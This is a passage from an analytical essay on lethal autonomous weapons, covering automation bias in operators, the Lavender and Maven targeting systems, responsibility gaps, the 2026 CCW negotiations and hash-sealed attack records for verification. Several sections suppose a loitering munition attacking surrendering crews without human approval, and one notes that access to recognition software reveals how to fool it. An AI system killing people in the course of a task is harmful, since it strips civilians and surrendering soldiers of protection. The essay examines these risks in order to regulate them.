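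The commander would prepare with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. In simulation, they would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow each decision and object to it. The directive would then describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, its permitted missions, the legal framework, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review. Devitt offers this as a method and does not settle what a particular directive should allow.

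For the munition, drafting the directive might be the most useful part, because the commander would have to write down what the munition should do when a crew gets out of a truck. If it cannot detect people, the commander would discover this while drafting, before the munition is used. The commander must then either choose another weapon or sign a directive under which the munition will attack crews who surrender, which few officers would want to sign.

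Devitt admits that the medical precedent is not encouraging. There is a great deal of evidence that care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. But a doctor who finds a gap in a directive can ask the family what the patient cared about, whereas a munition that has lost its communications link cannot consult anyone and will carry out even a bad instruction.

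The commander also differs from the patient in signing for other people's lives rather than their own. Devitt replies that commanders risk legal blame and lasting guilt, which should make them careful. That may be so, but they risk less than the truck crew does. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for any such directive to work.

### Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

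An operator's veto is useful only if the operator uses it when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this less likely. Operators may act on bad advice, or do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado, which was mistaken for a missile, and about ten days later a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, the equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and the units were used to relying on the automatic settings. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained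 to trust the system.

Amoroso and Tamburrini fairly cite the Patriot accidents as a tragic example of automation bias, but a more sceptical crew would have had the same minute to decide and the same missing signal, and might still have fired. Overruling a machine that is right can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

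Experiments show that people easily defer to AI. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study, participants tried to pick out a terrorist from a group. Half worked without AI, and none of them chose person C. The other half learned that an AI had identified C, and 35% of them chose C, more than chose anyone else. Everyone who chose C said they trusted AI and believed it made no mistakes.

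These were untrained people, and knowledge does seem to matter, though more of it doesn't always reduce bias. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives its operators one afternoon's introduction to AI might therefore make them worse at supervising it.

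Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a target, heard from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. This may be because all cadets learn about AI and military decisions, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and all were at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Most importantly, the cadets were filling in a survey that took about 12 minutes, not making decisions under missile fire.

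Improving a machine can make human supervision of it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one in 100 of the targets the software proposes is wrong, and a wary operator stops nine out of ten of these. Ten wrong attacks per 10,000 proposals get through. Engineers then improve the software until only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, but the operator relaxes and stops only one in ten of the wrong ones. Nine wrong attacks per 10,000 proposals still get through.

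Deferring to a machine is sometimes right. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* points out that AI advice may save lives where AI does better than people, but that trusting it too much leads to avoidable deaths where people would have done better alone. However good the software is, an operator who always agrees with it is not a fail-safe.

### How long people look at a target

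Evidence from recent wars mostly concerns software that recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. The best-known and most disputed case is Lavender, a system Israel's military used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that, according to anonymous intelligence officers, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The military denied this account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

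Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the important factor was the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept from the system. They rely on later press reporting, and no public record settles the question. If they are right, the important human decision came before any name appeared on a screen. If the scores are accurate, a commander who accepts names at 90% confidence accepts about 100 wrong ones in every thousand, and a reviewer would need far more than 20 seconds per name to find them.

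American forces have used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Before 2026, an army corps with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In this year's war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. These figures don't measure how long commanders considered each target once it reached them.

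Bode found that operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack. In another paper, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode cites reports that Ukraine has used loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person approved an attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 munition autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully controls the weapon's missions, although it had earlier advertised "autonomous and manual modes".

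### Schwarz's objection, and two replies

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better procedures can solve this. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position, Schwarz argues that the weapons change the people who use them. Under pressure, people fall back on quick, automatic thinking, so they suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. AI systems also use only what engineers can turn into data, which leaves out everything else about a situation, and operators cannot easily challenge a result when they cannot see how the system reached it. Because armies want these weapons for their speed, operators have less time to think. As a result, a person may remain legally in charge but lose the capacity to make a moral decision.

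Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome the first of these problems, but doubts that operators can form an accurate picture of how an AI system works. The West Point results give some reason to think training can help. Airports keep screeners alert by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Armies could similarly plant false targets in exercises, which would give operators a reason to check the munition's proposals, since they would know that some were deliberately wrong.

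The other reply concerns design. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the display to give operators access to the information behind a recommendation and an explanation they can understand. For the munition, that would mean showing the people beside the truck, not just a box labelled "military truck" and a score of 0.97. But they admit that deep neural networks mostly cannot provide such explanations, and they conclude that weapons that fail these requirements are incompatible with meaningful control, which is close to Schwarz's view.

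Neither reply addresses speed. If the munition dives four seconds after it finds a match, even the best-trained operator with the clearest display has only four seconds to decide. To allow more time, the army would have to make the munition circle until the operator responds, giving up some of the speed it paid for. Schwarz's argument is strongest against weapons that armies buy to act faster than people, and weaker against a munition that can wait.

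### When practice sets the standard

If armies get used to four seconds, they may come to see it as adequate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that something similar has been happening for decades: the use of weapons with autonomous features, such as air defences, has gradually set standards for what counts as meaningful human control while diplomats were still discussing it.

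In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss argues that norms emerge from the use of a system, whereas scholars usually suppose that states agree on a norm and then apply it. As people work with a system every day, its way of sorting the world comes to seem normal to them, and then appropriate. Bode and Huelss (2017) call the results "procedural norms", the standards of organisations such as militaries for how to do things properly. These standards are not put to a vote and are often unwritten.

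Bode's later paper traces the change through three kinds of system. Navies automated their air defences from the 1960s because crews could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles, and an estimated 89 states now operate air defences of some kind. Operators who had tracked targets became supervisors, with little to do until they suddenly had to decide in seconds about a system they did not fully understand. Loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries own, added uncertainty about where and when an attack would happen. Software that recommends targets now shapes decisions at earlier stages too. In every case a person stayed formally in charge while the job became harder to do well, and states continued to treat the result as acceptable.

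That last step is difficult to prove. States' use of a system shows that they tolerate it, perhaps only because they have nothing better. A navy can accept two seconds for a missile heading towards its ship without accepting two seconds for a truck with people in it. Practice can also become stricter, as it did with the Brimstone, and most states banned anti-personnel landmines after armies had used them for generations. Still, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new munition will point to the ones already in service. A reviewer who asks only whether the new one gives its operator as much control as the last will accept a little less control each time. Bode recommends that governments specify what each person in the process is supposed to achieve, so that there is a fixed standard to compare a weapon with.

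### Who answers for the dead crew?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots* contains the best-known version of the responsibility problem. It describes an imaginary aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A person who did this would be put on trial. But the programmers may have warned that the machine could make choices they had not foreseen, the commander did not choose this attack and could not have predicted it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that because a just war requires somebody to be, armies should not use such machines.

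Kwik replies that the commander did make choices, but made them earlier. A commander who knew how the weapon worked and could predict what it might do had the knowledge that blame requires. A commander who picked the wrong weapon for the place, or failed to set the limits that a reasonable officer would have set, caused the result. The tracing condition uses much the same reasoning. Claiming not to have understood the software does not necessarily excuse the commander either, since launching a weapon one does not understand can itself be the fault.

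Kwik's reply works well for the munition over the village road, because a commander can find out beforehand that the target profile takes no account of raised hands. Sparrow, however, was thinking of much more independent machines. The reply is less convincing when the launch was careful and the munition kills a crew because of a fault that no one could have discovered. One can call this a responsibility gap or an accident like those caused by faulty shells, but an army that buys systems nobody can fully examine is choosing to have more such accidents.

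Criminal law leaves a wider gap in responsibility than moral argument does. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a munition cannot do. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with the launch itself, and for most war crimes they would have to prove intent or knowledge, so carelessness is often not enough.

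Human control may also assign accountability to the wrong person. Devitt calls soldiers "cooked apples" when a complex system leaves them without real understanding or power but still in a position to take the blame. An operator who has four seconds to press a veto button is an obvious candidate. Putting such a person in the process would satisfy a rule that somebody must be accountable, but it would be unjust.

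States are easier to hold responsible than individuals because a state answers for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation, without anyone having to prove what an individual intended. This gives governments a reason to test weapons properly and refuse bad ones. State responsibility does not replace criminal trials, which exist to condemn and punish. The Nuremberg tribunal insisted that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". Before a state pays compensation for the truck crew, someone also has to establish that the munition belonged to that state and that the crew had their hands up, probably from records that only that state holds.

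## What have states agreed, and could they verify one another?

When a munition kills a truck crew that had surrendered, the army that launched it will usually hold the only good records of what happened. Other states can take that army's word, or they can agree on rules and a way to check who follows them. States have discussed rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they all accepted a text, though many regretted it.

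### The text of 4 September

The UN expert group officially adopted its final report on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, "stopped the clock" that evening, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that delegates finished early the next morning. The non-binding report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a possible future agreement.

In den Bosch summed up the elements a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, confirm that IHL applies to them, require "control and human judgment", list precautions for each stage of a weapon's life, and deal with responsibility. The description covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, and without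 intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, rather than its makers' intentions. On that reading, a munition that normally waits for an operator's approval is still covered if it can also attack without approval.

In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with a June draft and found that the report lacked many of the draft's safeguards. The table starts from the earlier GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 and relies on accounts of the final text by in den Bosch, Human Rights Watch and Hankyoreh 21.

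| | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Anticipating effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Prohibition deleted |
| Testing | States should test, so that people understand the weapon and its effects, and should review significant changes | Use and effects only have to be such that people can understand them; the clause on reviewing changes deleted |
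| Machine learning | The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Accounts conflict |

Delegates spent much of the final week on the change in word order shown in the first row. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that, in the older phrase, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and human control means being able to act on that judgement by starting, changing or stopping the attack. If "human" describes only the judgement, a state could argue that software may exercise the control, for example by turning the munition back at the edge of its ten square kilometres. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach the word to both, but days after the adoption it described the text as affirming "human control and judgment", so the wording evidently allows that reading too.

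Israel objected to the prohibition in the second row. It argued that IHL requires commanders to make a reasonable estimate based on what they know before an attack, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it, and that surprises are common in battle. The United States considered the prohibition redundant because another sentence already required lawful use. Austria replied that it had long been in the drafts without objection and only reflected existing law.

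Israel is right that an unforeseeable accident is not a crime, but the deleted sentence asked for no more foresight than IHL already requires, because a commander has to anticipate harm to judge proportionality. Removing it probably changes nobody's legal duties. However, a reviewer could have cited the sentence to reject a munition because nobody knows what it will do over a village road.

The December draft called for people to understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and effects through tests and realistic simulations. In den Bosch changed "are understood" to "can be understood" because, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), understanding is difficult to ensure. But it might be possible to understand a munition's effects even if nobody has yet done the work.

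Accounts of the last row conflict. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the clause on mission parameters was removed, but the United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye's delegate was still explaining on the final evening how his government read a paragraph 36(d) on that subject. Either the clause was removed in the last few hours or a weaker version survived. The clause matters because a munition could learn during its hour in the air that enemy soldiers also use pickups, and start attacking pickups that no commander had approved as targets.

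### Four words that disappeared

The most revealing deletion was a demand that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The legal scholar Rain Liivoja notes in a paper's abstract that the expert group repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it (Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). National policies on military AI also largely avoid the term.

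The December draft contained none of the four words. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots responded that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. The June draft included them, as did paragraph 39(c) of the July draft report. The ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph because, together with the ban on unforeseeable effects, it put the law against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

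On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a delegate from the University of Nottingham answered that engineers already use these words, and offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed, but said it had never asked for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, since people who know how a system reaches its results can look for bias in it.

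In den Bosch tried to save the paragraph by explaining the terms, but the final report contains none of the four words. It keeps the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

The objection about vagueness has some force against "predictable", which can refer to the weapon's behaviour or to the results of using it. It has very little force against "traceable", because investigators either can or cannot obtain the munition's last images and reconstruct what it did with them. Traceability is also the property other states would most need to check an attack.

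Human Rights Watch lists three other losses. The final text covers only IHL instead of all international law, and it no longer refers to ethical considerations or to design and development. Leaving out design is serious because engineers decide at that stage whether a munition will detect raised hands. Under a further paragraph, states were not to manufacture or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but In den Bosch dropped it because "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) concludes that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these weapons, and recommends continuous legal review of materially modified systems.

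### Why states want different things

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people, and it would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces would end up using such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

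These proposals might not save the truck crew. The munition's target profile describes a truck, not a person, and an army truck is arguably military by nature. The crew would die because they were standing beside a permitted target. A ban on targeting people would remove the most dangerous weapons, but states would still need to require that the remaining weapons, or their operators, detect a surrender.

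Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and references to human rights law. It told delegates in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that both could wait for treaty negotiations, but that adopting anything weaker than the existing draft would undo their progress. Delegates then adopted a weaker text, and within days Human Rights Watch judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Campaigners seem to have decided that starting negotiations matters more than the text they start from.

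Austria, one of the governments pressing hardest for a treaty, fears that without one, countries will develop a "myriad" of national interpretations that erode the law. It also argued that another round of discussion would not resolve anything the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. That prediction was reasonable, since several objections that week concerned sentences that had been under discussion for years.

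Russia sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It maintains that IHL already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Existing law does forbid killing the crew, but it does not specify how an army must show beforehand that its munition will spare them. A treaty could specify this.

The American delegation described its concerns as largely technical. Countries belong to different treaties, and the United States, which never joined Additional Protocol I, does not want a consensus text to present that protocol's rules as binding on everyone. That aim is legitimate, but the United States also opposed the legally binding rules that around 100 countries wanted, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report.

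Türkiye joined the consensus after recording its own interpretation of the text. It holds that the text sets no new legal standards, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that "control" does not mean constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposes using the text as a step towards a treaty. Other states need not accept this interpretation, but nothing in the non-binding text contradicts it.

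Britain, France and Germany have tried to stay between these groups, though they do not always agree. In 2022 France and Germany joined five other European countries in proposing a "two-tier" approach, which would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. In 2023 Britain joined the United States and others in drafting articles based on existing IHL. In September 2026 France said that the text was not a treaty and that France could live with it, while Britain asked for a next step that could "command broad support". The case for this caution is that a treaty without the largest military powers would leave out many of the armies most likely to use the weapons. But it also means that the most reluctant government largely determines what everyone else can agree on.

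### Two more years

At the Review Conference, held every five years or so, the parties had to decide what to do with the elements. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans circulating in October. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

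Support for a treaty kept growing. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states wanted binding rules. Because decisions require consensus, a majority of this size still cannot outvote the other states, although it can embarrass them.

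The conference ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to develop new rules within two years but did not decide whether they will be legally binding. The Reuters report in The News International also names Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both the United States and Russia. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

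### Counting launchers and reading software

Suppose the talks lead states to accept a binding rule that a person must approve every attack near a road, and Alpha then suspects that Beta's munitions attack without approval. The CCW has no inspectors, so the two states would need a new arrangement to check whether this is happening.

Arms inspectors have mostly counted physical objects. Under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could each visit the other country's bases up to 18 times a year to check missiles, launchers and warheads. A missile silo takes a long time to build and is visible from space, but the munition's autonomy may depend on one line in a settings file. Inspectors might find 400 munitions in Beta's depot, all set to wait for an operator, and an engineer could change the setting on every one that night.

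Beta could let the inspectors read its software, but anyone who can study the recognition software can also search for a paint pattern that fools it. Beta could therefore be helping a possible enemy defeat its weapons. Türkiye has stated that nothing in the September text requires states to share source code or training data, and few governments that build such weapons are likely to object to that reading.

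Even if a state disclosed every parameter of a weapon's neural network, inspectors could not tell from them whether the weapon would stop an attack when someone raises their hands in surrender. They would also need proof that the deployed weapon runs the software they examined.

States may not know which objects to inspect. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final text covers any components that operate together. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination may change with each attack. An inspector at a depot would see a camera, a server and a launcher, none of which is an autonomous weapon on its own.

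### A sealed record of every attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Their 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, assumed a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but permits remotely controlled ones. Because the two can look the same from outside, a state would have to be able to show afterwards that a person had ordered a given attack. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

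1. The control station records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave and when, and who was responsible for the attack.
2. A tamper-resistant device calculates a "hash" from the finished record. This is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel of the record.
3. The state keeps the record secret and gives only the hash, with the time, to an international organisation. Nobody can work out the contents of the record from the hash.
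4. If another state complains about an attack, or as a random check, the organisation asks for the record of that attack.
5. Inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches the one they hold, nobody has altered the record since the state handed over the code.
6. The inspectors look in the record for a human decision, meaning a named person who saw this target and ordered this attack at a time that fits the evidence on the ground.

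The advantage is that a state reveals almost nothing until somebody questions an attack, and even then it need not reveal everything. If engineers calculate separate hashes for the video, the commands and the names, the state can disclose the commands and withhold the video, which would hide how good its cameras are. An enemy might infer from the number of hashes how many attacks a state had made, but the state could combine a day's hashes into one.

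The sooner a state must hand over its hashes, the less time it has to invent a record. Given a week, it could film an actor at a control desk. But a submarine, or a ground unit whose communications are jammed, cannot always report within minutes, so a treaty with such a short deadline would need exceptions, and a state that wanted to cheat would use them.

### What the seal can prove

A matching hash proves that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. If the record is accurate, it also links the attack to a person, which would make it much harder for an army to blame a malfunction for an attack that somebody ordered. The records that the US Senate committee has proposed would contain similar material, but they would be for American investigators. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would let outsiders check that the army had not altered its record after learning who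 died.

The hash cannot prove that the record was true to begin with, because a false record also gets a valid hash. The device that creates the seal therefore has to receive its data directly from the weapon and the control station, and both Alpha and Beta have to trust the people who built the device.

An attack with no record is harder to detect. Inspectors would need outside evidence of an explosion at 2.47 p.m., such as wreckage, satellite images or a villager's phone video, and would have to show that no hash matches it. Beta could reply that an artillery shell caused the explosion, or that Alpha flies the same munition.

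Random checks are better at detecting widespread cheating than rare cheating. Suppose Beta files records for 1,000 attacks, and 50 of those attacks lacked a genuine human decision. If inspectors open 60 records at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 50. If Beta cheats in only three attacks, the chance drops to about 17%. The inspectors would still have to recognise that a record was false.

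Even an honest record may contain little that would have helped the truck crew. An operator who approved the strike after looking at the screen for two seconds leaves the same kind of command as one who looked for two minutes, although the times in the record might show how quickly the first one acted. With the munition over the village road, nobody approves individual strikes. The record would show that at 2 p.m. a commander ordered attacks on military trucks within an area of ten square kilometres for one hour. Inspectors could trace the 2.47 p.m. strike back to that order without a gap and correctly report that a human was responsible, but they would not learn whether the crew's raised hands could have stopped it.

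### Cheaper measures

Governments reluctant to seal their attack records could begin with less demanding measures. These reveal more about what people do than about what the munition responds to, though states could adapt some of them to test the munition.

The December draft encouraged states to share how they review weapons, voluntarily and with allowance for military and commercial secrets. Few countries openly run regular reviews, so this could give others a procedure to copy. Alpha would learn who sits on Beta's review panel and what questions they ask, but not how Beta's munition performed.

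States could use shared scenarios to learn how others interpret the law. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four breakfast workshops during the final session of the expert group, at which delegates worked through cases from the UNIDIR catalogue. If governments exchanged written answers to such cases, Alpha might discover before a war that Beta's lawyers would allow an attack on a convoy that its own lawyers would forbid. But the answers would not show how Beta's weapons behave. Beta's lawyers may give the right answer about a surrendering crew even if its munition has no category for surrender.

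A demonstration at least involves the weapon. European states have long shown one another new types of tanks and aircraft under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. Beta could invite foreign officers to a range to watch its munition spare a crew with raised hands. But the host would choose the munition, the software, the weather and the actors, and could switch off the truck's engine beforehand. The visitors would learn much more if they picked the munition from the depot and staged their own pairs of scenes, with the engine cold in one and running in the other. They could also take a hash of the software to compare later with any munition they recovered from a battlefield. A host that agreed to this would risk showing its visitors how to fool the weapon, so close allies are the most likely to try it.

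Inquiries into incidents start with the dead and the wreckage rather than what a state chooses to show. The December draft called for states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, which leaves the army to investigate itself. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has existed since 1991 to conduct international investigations, but it needs the consent of the states involved, either in advance or for the particular case, and it did not carry out its first investigation until 2017.

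Most inquiries would focus on people, because investigators know how to establish who launched a munition and what the commander had been told. They could also examine the machine if the state gave them its software and the images from its last seconds. Engineers could then edit the images so that the surrendering crew's hands were down, rerun the software, and see whether the decision changed. If the decision was to attack either way, the surrender had not affected it. For this test to be possible, the munition would have to transmit its images before it exploded, and the government would have to let foreigners examine its weapon over deaths it may not admit to having caused.
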